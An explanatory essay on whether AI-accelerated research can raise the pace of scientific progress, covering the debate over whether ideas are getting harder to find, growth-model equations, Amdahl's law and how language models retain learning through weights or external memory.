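# How fast AI-accelerated discovery could advance, and whether continual learning could sustain it

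## The question and the terms it needs

AI-accelerated discovery is research in which AI systems do part of the work, such as proposing hypotheses, proving theorems, writing code or planning experiments. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how this will affect the pace of science and technology in the long run. Some expect a burst of results that tails off. Others expect a lasting increase in pace, or even a loop in which AI speeds up the research that advances AI. A related dispute is whether AI systems can keep learning from their own work after release.

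To see where the disagreement lies, suppose that an AI system finds a way to train language models with half the usual computing power.

A discovery may use up one of a limited stock of easy results. *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (Works in Progress, 2022) describes a common picture of this, an orchard where the pickers strip the lowest branches first and then need ladders. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that researchers can find each idea only once. He gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already made and cannot repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

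The discovery may also make other results possible. With cheaper training, a small laboratory can run experiments it could not afford before, and some of those may turn up methods nobody was looking for. In the basic model of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a higher level of achievement can make the next improvement either harder or easier.

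Finally, the discovery may make the next AI system better at research, so that it finds things its predecessor could not. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. Only some discoveries contribute to it. A better training method does so directly, but even a valuable new drug has no obvious effect on the next language model.

All of this can happen at once, and the training method in the example would probably do a bit of each. So the disagreement is mostly about how large each effect is, which is hard to argue about usefully until everyone measures the same thing.

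### What "the rate of progress" measures

When people talk about how fast discovery advances, they may mean any of at least three quantities. The simplest is the number of findings, such as papers, patents, theorems or new drugs. These are easy to count, but a count gives a trivial result the same weight as an important one.

Another is the growth rate of a performance measure. For computer chips, the usual measure is the number of transistors, which has doubled about every two years for nearly half a century. For farming, it might be corn yield per acre. For AI, one such measure is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute (the amount of computation used in training) needed to reach a given level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues give one simple version of this measure, by which algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language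 model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly two and a half times a year.

The last is growth in economic output, the value of everything an economy produces. It can stay steady while a performance measure rises sharply. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years.

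Findings and performance can come apart too, and heart disease is a good example. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, counted the medical publications on heart disease and found that the yearly number rose about fivefold between 1968 and 2011. They also estimated how many years of life the falling death rate from heart disease was saving. That figure went up and down over the decades but showed no large trend. Medicine kept saving lives throughout; it just did not save them five times faster. (Bloom and colleagues treat the publications as a sign of how much research was going on, and not as its output. Anyone who counts papers as progress is making the opposite choice.)

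This matters for AI because a system that produces thousands of correct results has certainly raised the number of findings, but it may not have raised anything else. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar gap at a later stage. In what they call a narrow acceleration, AI systems rapidly get better at improving algorithms, and algorithmic efficiency improves faster, but the broader abilities that drive economic output do not.

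### Effort, productivity and elasticity

Whichever measure one picks, the next question is how much research effort it took to change it. Research effort is everything that goes into research in a period, combined into one quantity. People, machines and materials are counted in different units, so Bloom and colleagues divide total research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. If such a worker earns $100,000, a laboratory that spends $10 million a year has a research effort of 100 "effective" researchers, even if only 60 people work there and the rest of the money goes on equipment.

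AI complicates the calculation because some of the researchers are now programs running on chips. To account for this, Cunningham and colleagues track the growth of each input (people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers) and weight each growth rate by that input's share of spending.

Research productivity is the growth rate of the performance measure divided by the research effort behind it. Suppose 100 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2% in a year, and a generation later it takes 200 researchers to raise it by another 2%. Research productivity has halved, even though the yield is growing as fast as before and the researchers may be just as able as their predecessors. Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in most of the fields they examined. Chips are the best-known case: the effort needed to double chip density rose 18-fold from the early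 1970s, while the pace of doubling stayed steady.

The definition uses percentage growth. A field that adds the same number of bushels per acre every year, with the same staff, will therefore show falling research productivity, because those bushels are a smaller percentage of the total each year. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. For life expectancy, which tends to rise by a steady number of years per decade, they count the years gained instead of percentage growth.

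Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If a laboratory increases only its computing power by 1% and its research produces 0.4% more improvements, the elasticity of improvements with respect to computing power is 0.4. The output grows proportionally less than the input if the elasticity is below 1, and more if it is above 1.

An elasticity can change over time. Extra computing power may help a great deal while chips are scarce, but hardly at all once the laboratory has too few people to decide what to run on them. An estimate from one period is therefore unreliable for a period in which AI systems do much more of the work.

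### How a language model holds what it has learned

Whether a discovery improves later AI research also depends on how the discovery gets into an AI system. Most of the systems considered here are built around language models, which learn in an unusual way.

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start random. In the main stage of training, the model predicts the next word or part of a word in a stretch of text, and a training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. After a great many adjustments, the weights hold a great deal of information about language, facts and methods of reasoning. Developers then train the model further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, to make it useful and shape its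 behaviour.

Then they release it, and the weights normally stop changing, so they are called frozen weights. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, telling a model that it did a good job in a conversation doesn't change its weights. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes freezing to the cost and complexity of continual updates. New training can also overwrite old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. And a model that learned from every user would learn from malicious ones too. Transformer adds a concern from the computer scientist Yejin Choi that a model's safety tests may no longer be valid once the model has changed.

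A released model can still adapt in two ways without changing its weights. A model working on a long proof might notice that a certain substitution simplifies the problem.

For the rest of that session it can keep using the substitution, because its earlier work is still part of its current input. This is in-context learning, which means adapting to information in the input without changing the weights. It can be powerful, since the input can be very long. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro model could take in about two million tokens (words or parts of words), which Transformer puts at around 25 novels. But the model loses what it learned when the session ends and the input is gone. *Learning on the Job* (2026), from a firm called The Memory Company, describes how an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps) works out a difficult request one day and starts from zero when the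 same request arrives the next.

The obvious remedy is to have the system write the substitution down. External memory consists of notes, files or databases that a system writes and later reads back into its input. When a chatbot seems to remember a user from last month, it is usually reading stored text. Adding every old note to the input does not work for long, because the input grows with each problem solved. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) compares this with retrieving a limited number of relevant notes for each query. Retrieval limits the input's length, but the system has to find the right note.

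Getting the substitution into the model's weights requires more training. If the training works, the model can use the substitution without a reminder, and perhaps identify where it applies in problems that look quite different.

Each place has advantages the other lacks. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in AI systems, describes memory in the weights as fast to consult but fragile when edited and hard to audit. External memory uses more resources per query, but people can inspect it and, in principle, reverse a mistake. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) explains that an experience is hard to locate, let alone remove, once training has spread it across the weights. Practical systems increasingly use both.

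Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as continual learning. The term ordinarily means learning from a stream of new experience after training, with lasting effect and without losing earlier abilities. Transformer counts only changes to the weights as learning proper, while *Learning on the Job* applies the term to a frozen model whose notes improve. The distinction matters mainly because notes are limited by the frozen model's ability to use what it reads, just as an expert's notebook can help a beginner without making them an expert.

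### A jump, a faster pace or an acceleration

Forecasts of AI-driven progress tend not to distinguish between three outcomes that would lead to very different worlds. The outcomes are easiest to tell apart on a chart whose vertical axis gives every doubling the same height, so that steady percentage growth is a straight line.

A one-time jump in level looks like a step on a graph. AI systems work through a backlog of problems that were within reach but that nobody had time for, and the measure rises quickly. Growth then returns to its old rate, so the line stays above its old path and runs parallel to it.

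If the growth rate rises permanently, the line bends once and then stays straight at a steeper slope. Growth rates have risen before. Trammell and Korinek (2023) note in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that world economic growth accelerated with the Industrial Revolution, and that output per person in industrial countries has since grown at a roughly constant rate.

In a self-sustaining acceleration, the growth rate keeps rising even though no outside input, such as people or computing power, is growing. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. The condition about outside inputs is essential because, if companies are also buying more chips every year, the chips may explain all of the acceleration.

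A hypothetical example shows why the three are easy to confuse. Suppose a performance measure starts at 1 and would ordinarily double every ten years, but AI raises it to 4 in the first decade instead of 2.

| | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| One-time jump | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Permanently higher growth rate | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 4 | 32 | 512 |

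The three AI cases have the same value at the ten-year mark, so it is impossible to tell them apart from the starting and ten-year values alone. Distinguishing them requires looking at the mechanism that produces those values.

Cunningham and colleagues use an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when the level of technology rises by 1%. It counts every route by which past progress affects later progress, including better AI researchers. If the flow rises by exactly 1%, improvements grow in proportion to the level they build on, and the growth rate stays constant. If the flow rises by less, growth fades unless somebody keeps adding people or chips. If it rises by more, each round of progress makes the next one proportionally larger, and the acceleration sustains itself.

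Even then, the acceleration need not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of AI development much more than others, which can produce what they call growth spurts. Their example is kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels currently get 50% of what the hardware could deliver, AI systems might improve them at a fast and rising pace for a while, but could at most double their efficiency.

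## Whether research gets harder as it advances

AI systems may soon add a great deal of research effort, but how much it achieves depends on how hard the remaining problems are. If each doubling of a performance measure takes more work than the one before, a field needs ever more effort to keep advancing at the same rate, and much of the effort AI adds will go toward maintaining that rate.

The best-known evidence that research gets harder as it advances is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which Bloom and colleagues released as a working paper in 2017 and published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They tested the assumption, common to many models of economic growth, that a constant number of researchers can keep a measure of progress growing by the same percentage every year indefinitely. Research productivity fell in nearly every case they examined, whereas it would have stayed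 flat if the assumption held.

### From research spending to research productivity

The calculation is easiest to follow for computer chips. On the output side, Bloom and colleagues express the two-yearly doubling of chip density from 1971 to 2014 as steady growth of 35% a year. (That is the continuously compounded rate. From one year to the next, the increase is about 41%.)

To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues collected the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba also did plenty of unrelated research, so the study counts their spending only in proportion to the share of their patents that dealt with semiconductors. It then divides each year's total by the average income of college-educated men to get the number of effective researchers. That income was $20,516 in 1976, according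 to *Issues with Bloom et al's “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021), a long critique that took the figure from the study's data files. At that rate, $10 million of chip research counts as about 487 researchers.

Chip density grew about 35% a year in both 1971 and 2014, but the research effort behind that growth rose 18-fold. Research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by research effort, therefore fell 18-fold. It declined by 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years. Had productivity stayed at its 1971 level, chip density would have been growing 18 times as fast by 2014.

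The size of the decline depends on whose spending is counted. For the whole industry, the narrowest measure gives an 8-fold fall and the broadest a 26-fold one. For Intel alone the fall is 347-fold, largely because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and then grew enormously. Help from other fields can't easily explain the decline. If a new material from elsewhere improves chips, chip researchers look more productive than they are, so such help would hide a decline unless there used to be much more of it.

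### The same calculation in other fields

For crops, Bloom and colleagues measured growth in yield per acre. For drugs they counted new approvals in the United States, for diseases the years of life saved, and for firms the growth of sales. For the economy as a whole they used total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't account for. Their main results look like this:

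| Case | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 5-fold | down 12-fold |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
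| New drugs | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | up 16-fold | down 23-fold |
| Listed US firms, by sales | three decades | up 4-fold | down 9-fold |

Cotton is the exception, but only if the measure of research includes work on pesticides and weedkillers as well as seeds. Including that work also changes the corn figure by a factor of more than four, so the direction of these results is much more certain than their size.

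In cancer research, the years of life saved associated with each published clinical trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas in some areas may get easier to find at first and harder later. If AI opens up a new line of research and early results come quickly, that pace may therefore not last.

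The firm data are broader but cruder. Sales can change for many reasons besides research, and the main sample leaves out decades of shrinking sales. To check whether this exclusion produced the result, Bloom and colleagues put the weak performers back in and counted any growth below 1% as 1%. Research productivity still fell about eightfold over three decades. Roughly one firm in eight went against the trend.

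The economy-wide figure fell 41-fold, and nearly all of that decline came from a 23-fold rise in research effort, while growth slowed by a factor of less than two. On these numbers, the United States has had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

These calculations use graduate pay to convert research spending into a number of researchers. That pay may understate what a researcher of constant quality costs, because the average graduate becomes less exceptional as more people go to college. *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) tries two other conversions. With these, research productivity still falls, but by 5.8% or 5.6% a year rather than 6.8% for chips, and by a little over 4% rather than a little over 5% for the whole economy.

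A steep fall in research productivity also doesn't mean that a field is nearly exhausted. Chip research productivity fell by about 7% a year while chip density grew by 35%, so productivity fell by only 0.2% for each 1% of progress. Across the economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while TFP grew by about 1.5%, a fall of more than 3% for each 1% of progress. By this standard, chips were the easiest field in the study. Their research productivity fell fast because so much money went into them and they advanced so far. The ratio of productivity decline to progress, more than the yearly decline, goes into the equation that turns such findings into a forecast.

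### Easy results first

The figures show that the same growth now takes more effort, but not why. The obvious explanation is the orchard picture, which economists call fishing out. Even Paul Romer, whose 1990 growth model assumed constant research productivity, agreed in a 2018 interview quoted by Guzey and colleagues that something must be offsetting the huge increase in the number of researchers. He named fishing out as one possibility and the short-run cost of expanding research quickly as another.

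Most of the evidence for fishing out is the decline in research productivity that it is meant to explain, because nobody can count the ideas left to find. The early rise in cancer research productivity also fits badly with the simplest version, in which every field starts with its best results and becomes less productive from there. If fishing out is the main cause of the decline, though, AI systems face it too.

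### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*) proposed that research gets harder because everybody is born knowing nothing, so the more a field has discovered, the more a newcomer must learn before adding to it. Researchers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or they can learn a narrower slice and work in teams. He gives the microprocessor as an example of such teamwork. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

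If the burden is growing, inventors should start later, specialise more and work in larger teams. Jones tested this with 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999, and used a public-records website to find the ages of about 55,000 inventors. The average team grew from 1.73 to 2.33 people, and teams grew in all 36 technological categories. The age at first patent rose by about eight months per decade. Inventors also became less likely to switch fields between patents. The age data are the weakest evidence, because the inventors whose birth dates he found were not a random sample.

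Jones also compared fields. He estimated how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Where this citation tree was larger, inventors were more specialised and worked in larger teams, but they were no older when they started. Jones's explanation is that few people would enter a field that demanded many more years of study for the same expected income, so people in fields with more to learn study a narrower part instead of studying for longer.

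The pattern also holds for famous innovators. Benjamin Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors made their achievements rose by six years over the twentieth century. The productive span of their lives narrowed because they became less productive when young and did not make up for it later.

So there is better direct evidence for the burden of knowledge than for fishing out. But the two have much the same effect on growth in Jones's model, so growth figures alone can't show how much each contributes. The difference matters a lot for AI. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a sufficiently general AI system could read all the relevant publications at once, so the burden would not hold it back. If much of the historical decline comes from the time people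 need to learn, AI research might avoid that part of it.

### Duplicated effort

Two teams that race to the same result produce only one result between them. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes" and model it by raising the number of researchers to a power. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas if the power is 1, but raises it by only 68% if the power is 3/4.

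Bloom and colleagues use an exponent of 1 on the number of researchers for their main results and also try 3/4. At 3/4, an 18-fold increase in chip researchers counts as slightly less than a 9-fold increase, so research productivity still falls almost ninefold. Duplication on that scale would explain a meaningful part of the measured decline but leave most of it unexplained. Economists haven't agreed on a value, and some have even considered values above 1, on the grounds that researchers benefit from having more colleagues.

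There is little direct evidence on this. The online appendix cites work by Akcigit and Liu suggesting that drug researchers increasingly repeat one another's failed approaches. Bloom and colleagues also expect more duplication when research expands suddenly than when it grows over decades. Since AI could multiply the number of researchers within a few years, the milder long-run estimates may be too optimistic for AI-driven research.

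Some extra research may not aim at new results. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be shifting towards "defensive" R&D, which protects their market position. Productivity per researcher would then fall even if good ideas were as plentiful as ever.

### Whether the result depends on expecting exponential growth

These explanations all assume that research productivity has declined. Guzey and colleagues object that the decline follows from the study's definition of an idea as something that raises a measure by a fixed percentage. They calculate that chips were gaining transistors 1,155,546 times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times the researchers. If an idea is instead defined as something that adds a fixed number of transistors, the same chips and researchers imply that research productivity rose about 64,000-fold.

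They also object that the study switches units, using percentage growth for crops but years gained for life expectancy, although both have risen by roughly constant amounts. In *Great Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article for general readers, the economists wrote that "untapped ideas" were becoming more expensive to find. Guzey and colleagues reasonably reply that the study never measured ideas in that everyday sense.

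Bloom and colleagues respond, in a reply the critics print alongside their essay, that ideas have no natural unit. They chose exponential growth because it lies behind a century of rising living standards. They add that where a measure has grown only linearly despite exponential growth in effort, exponential growth must be even harder to achieve.

In an invented example from the critique, a constant number of researchers works on wheat for forty years. Yield growth falls from 3% a year to 2%, but the yearly gain rises from 3 bushels an acre to 5.4 because the yield is much higher by the end. Whether wheat ideas have become harder to find depends on what counts as one idea, but under any definition these researchers can clearly no longer deliver 3% growth. The objection therefore undermines the study's title more than its finding, and a forecast of growth rates depends only on the finding.

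Guzey and colleagues also question the count of chip researchers. They start from the study's own narrower 8-fold figure, halve it because semiconductors have found many other uses, and divide it by four because the best engineers may have left for software. They then halve it again on the assumption that ageing firms have become slow and bureaucratic, which leaves less effort per doubling than in 1971. They present this as a hypothetical exercise and don't believe the result. The point about talent has some merit, since Bloom and colleagues rely on pay to reflect ability. Steve Wozniak, who later co-founded Apple, earned $25,000 at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 1.22 times the graduate average.

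Their strongest objection is that studies of existing fields can miss progress in new ones. A study of vacuum tubes would have revealed little about the transistors that replaced them, and research on chips or corn today may be just as poor a guide to research as a whole. Bloom and colleagues include the economy-wide figure for this reason, but it relies on TFP, which is a poor measure of invention. In the United States, TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. In Italy, it was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although real income per person had doubled. The decline is therefore well established within many fields, but much less so for research as a whole.

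### Counting inventions instead

Another approach is to count inventions, using patents. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of R&D had risen. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk, reports from an earlier version of the study that the average firm's ratio of patents to R&D spending had risen by 50% since 1977. The ratio varies too much to be sure that it rose, but the article argues that the data rule out a fall as large as Bloom and colleagues report.

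Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, because firms might simply be patenting smaller inventions. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on it. The telephone and frozen foods both score in the top 5%. By this count, firms now produce three times as many breakthroughs per dollar of R&D as in 1977.

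This is the best evidence against the original finding, though patents aren't a constant measure of invention either. Benjamin Jones cites earlier studies in which patents per R&D worker or per dollar of R&D were falling, both across countries and in US manufacturing industries. Inventing may have become harder and then easier, but it seems at least as likely that firms' reasons for patenting changed.

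In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) used citations to measure whether a result replaces earlier work or extends it. Across some 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, the average score on their index fell steeply over several decades. Later authors should cite a result alone if it replaces earlier work, and together with its sources if it extends that work. The index therefore takes the number of later papers that cite only the result, subtracts the number that cite both the result and its sources, and divides the difference by the number that cite either or both. For example, if six papers cite only the result, two cite both and two cite only the sources, the index is (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4. It can range from −1 to 1.

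Part of that fall may come from faulty records. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that a paper with no listed references automatically gets the maximum score once it is cited, because the database lists no sources that the citing paper could also cite. Such entries are more common among older records, and most of the original documents do contain references that the database lacks. Holst and colleagues attribute the reported decline to these entries, but Park and colleagues have replied that a significant decline remains after excluding them. Either way, the index doesn't measure how much effort each result took, so it can't settle whether research productivity has fallen.

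### Markets and rivals

If inventions per dollar have held up, something else must explain why growth has not risen with research spending. Asterisk attributes this to markets. For example, if researchers kept breeding better seeds but farmers didn't hear of them or wouldn't risk planting them, average yields would stagnate. Bloom and colleagues would then record a fall in research productivity, even though the breeders were as productive as ever.

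The Asterisk article's main evidence is that productive firms no longer take business from unproductive ones as they used to. In a study of US firms by Decker and colleagues, the average firm's productivity kept growing at its old rate, but less productive firms gained market share. The stock market also responds less to a new patent than it once did. This fits Fort and colleagues' finding that, within firms, the link between patenting and productivity growth has stayed fairly steady while the growth not explained by patents has declined. According to the article, nobody has a clear explanation for why markets have changed, though market power, regulation and finance are possible causes.

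Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) reach a similar conclusion about ideas in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, but they blame competition. Using census data on US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, they estimated that a firm's productivity had become much more responsive to its research. But rivals' research had also become more effective, so each innovation became obsolete sooner.

A firm that adds 10 units of useful knowledge a year and loses 10% of its stock each year will level off at 100 units, where its yearly losses equal its gains. If it loses 20%, it will level off at 50, even though its researchers are working just as well. This could reconcile the study with the firm-level figures from Bloom and colleagues, who measure research by its effect on sales, because rivals can take those sales away.

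Neither explanation easily accounts for chips. Transistor density is an engineering measure, and the industry did achieve its doublings and sell the results. In their 2021 response to Guzey and colleagues, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone really believes that the effective number of constant-quality researchers behind Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. That response came before the papers on patents and R&D returns, but neither paper gives a reason to answer yes. Markets and rivalry seem much more plausible as causes for whole economies than for particular technologies. To the extent that they are the cause, faster discovery by AI would produce more inventions without a matching rise in economic growth.

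### Whether AI research follows the pattern

*Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* looks for signs of a growing burden of knowledge in AI research. Its sample of 5,186 technical papers from 12 long-running journals and conferences and 1,422 prominent preprints spans 1983 to 2023. The numbers of authors and references per paper both rose over time, and rose faster among the preprints. Earlier studies found similar trends in mathematics and economics.

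This is weak evidence. A commenter on the post pointed out that graduate students now have to publish more, and that teaming up is one way to do it. Reference lists may also be longer simply because journals and reviewers expect it. The commenter also suspected, without having the figures to hand, that the number of AI papers was growing faster than the number of researchers, which would make ideas look easier to find. The author conceded that the original wording was too strong and described the result as a small addition to what other fields already suggest. Unlike the studies of mathematics and economics, the post doesn't separate newcomers from established researchers, who may collaborate and cite more.

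A better test would compare growth in AI's algorithmic efficiency with the research effort behind it, as Bloom and colleagues did with progress in chips. Existing estimates of this kind for AI software bear mainly on whether AI can speed up its own development. The counts of authors and references can't replace such estimates, because a field whose papers have more authors may still be making more progress per researcher.

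### What the two sides agree on

The sources disagree less about the basic pattern than their titles suggest. Asterisk accepts that research effort has risen a great deal while productivity growth has not. Guzey and colleagues, who reject almost everything else in the study, think it extremely unlikely that the effort needed to double chip density stayed constant. In many fields, steady growth has come with rising effort. The sources still disagree about whether the cause is the ideas themselves, the people who look for them or the markets that put them to use.

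## How research effort turns into a rate of progress

Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) provides an equation that economists can use to work out what a burst of extra effort would do in a field where progress keeps getting harder. Many growth models of the time implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster, but Jones objected that the records of industrialised countries didn't show this. In his model, research still drives growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and so ultimately on population growth.

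### The equation

Let A be the level a field has reached, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and let R be research effort. Then:

yearly gain in A = R^λ × A^(1−β)

(Strictly there is also a constant in front, but it only sets the units.)

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for crowding, or duplicated effort. It equals 1 if researchers don't repeat each other's work and is lower if they do.

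The exponent β, or beta, stands for rising difficulty. It is easier to see in the growth rate, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

Each 1% rise in A therefore lowers the growth rate by about β%, unless effort rises to make up for it. If λ is 1, β is the percentage fall in research productivity for each 1% of progress. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2021) puts β at about 0.2 for computer chips and about 3 for the US economy.

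If β is 0, constant effort produces constant percentage growth. If β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help researchers make larger gains, but not large enough to keep the percentage from falling. If β is 1, constant effort adds the same amount every year. If β is above 1, constant effort adds less each year, and the US economy seems to be in this range. If β is below 0, growth speeds up as the level rises, even if effort stays constant.

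The equation also gives the steady growth rate. For R^λ ÷ A^β to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast. R^λ grows λ times as fast as R, and A^β grows β times as fast as A. So:

steady growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

For chips, with λ at 1 and β at 0.2, the ratio is 5. Research effort grew by nearly 7% a year, which gives growth in chip density of about 34%, close to the measured 35%. (This doesn't test the equation, because the value of β comes from the same data.)

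The ratio λ/β is the return to research. Along a steady path, A is proportional to R^(λ/β), so each doubling of effort eventually doubles A λ/β times. This holds for both yearly and cumulative effort, because the two grow at the same rate. One doubling of effort eventually produces five doublings of chip density, but raises the productivity of the US economy by only a third of a doubling, or about 26%.

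### What a one-time gain in effort buys

Suppose λ and β in the equation are both 1, so that the yearly gain in A equals R, and that both A and R triple every year. Tripling every year is much faster than progress in chips or crops, but not vastly faster than recent estimates for algorithmic efficiency.

Let A start at 1. To triple within a year, A has to grow at first by about 1.1 a year (the natural logarithm of 3), and faster as the year goes on. R therefore starts at 1.1. The table shows what happens to A if effort then takes a different course.

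| Research effort | A after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps tripling every year | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| Stops growing | 2.1 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Jumps tenfold, then stays flat | 12 | 34 | 56 |
| Jumps tenfold, then triples every year | 21 | 261 | 2,421 |

If effort stops growing, the same number of equally good researchers still add 1.1 to A every year. But by the fifth year A has reached 6.5 instead of 243, and adding 1.1 is only about 17% of 6.5.

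A year after a tenfold jump in research effort, A is four times higher than it would have been. But if effort stays flat after the jump, the old path overtakes the new one after about 3.3 years. An observer who measured progress only in the first year would probably have forecast that the new path would stay ahead.

If effort jumps tenfold and then resumes tripling, A ends up permanently about ten times higher than on the old path, but its growth rate returns to what it was. Since A was already tripling every year, being ten times higher puts it about 2.1 years ahead. A lasting increase in the growth rate requires effort to grow faster.

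The lead from a jump in research effort equals the time effort would otherwise have taken to grow by the same factor. It is short in this example only because effort was tripling every year. At the US pace, with effort doubling about every 13 years, a tenfold jump would give a lead of about 43 years, although much of the gain would take decades to arrive.

Charles Jones similarly argues that a fixed amount of schooling can't keep growth going. If 20 years of schooling make every researcher more productive, each new generation gets the same gain as the last. He calculates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of US growth since 1950. More than 80% came from better education, less waste of talent and other resources, and a larger share of people in research. These changes can't all continue indefinitely, so he thinks growth could slow markedly.

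Like extra schooling, an AI assistant that doubles every researcher's productivity would not by itself raise the long-run growth rate. For that, AI would have to make research effort keep growing faster than it did before, for instance because the assistants keep improving.

### When only some steps get faster

AI may write the code in an afternoon but leave the rest of a researcher's work as slow as before. So far we have treated R as a single quantity, which assumes that AI speeds up everything researchers do.

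Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and AI does eight weeks' worth of the work ten times faster. Those eight weeks shrink to 0.8, the other two stay as they are, and the project takes 2.8 weeks. The whole is about 3.6 times faster. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI does 80% of a ten-week project, the other 20% still takes two weeks, so the project can never become more than five times faster, even if AI does its part instantly. Doing that 80% ten times faster makes the whole project about 3.6 times faster, and doing it a hundred times faster raises this to 4.8. Keeping AI at ten times faster but extending it to 90% of the work raises it further, to 5.3.

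If AI speeds up only a small part of a research project, the project finishes only slightly sooner. Blekhman supposes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5% of a project's timeline. Doing both a hundred times faster would then shorten the project by less than 5%.

A fixed speed-up of this kind works like a one-time rise in effort. In the tripling example, research that becomes 3.6 times faster and stays that way gains a lead of about 1.2 years. At the five-fold limit, the lead would be about 1.5 years.

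### The slowest essential step

Economists have applied similar reasoning to whole economies. Charles Jones calls the steps that hold everything else back "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The idea goes back to a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold, and nothing else about its engineering could make up for that.

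Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's essay by the managing editor of the journal that published it, gives two of the essay's illustrations. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so free and unlimited software would help but wouldn't bring unlimited growth. In the second illustration, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which Jones takes to be half of all economic inputs, and total output rises by 19%. Both illustrations depend heavily on the assumption that the other inputs are hard to replace.

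Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how weak links affect research itself. He treats research as a large set of tasks and combines their outputs using a kind of average that gives the most weight to the lowest values. His main case is the harmonic mean, which also underlies Amdahl's law. If two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1 and one improves without limit, their harmonic mean approaches 2, while their ordinary average rises without limit.

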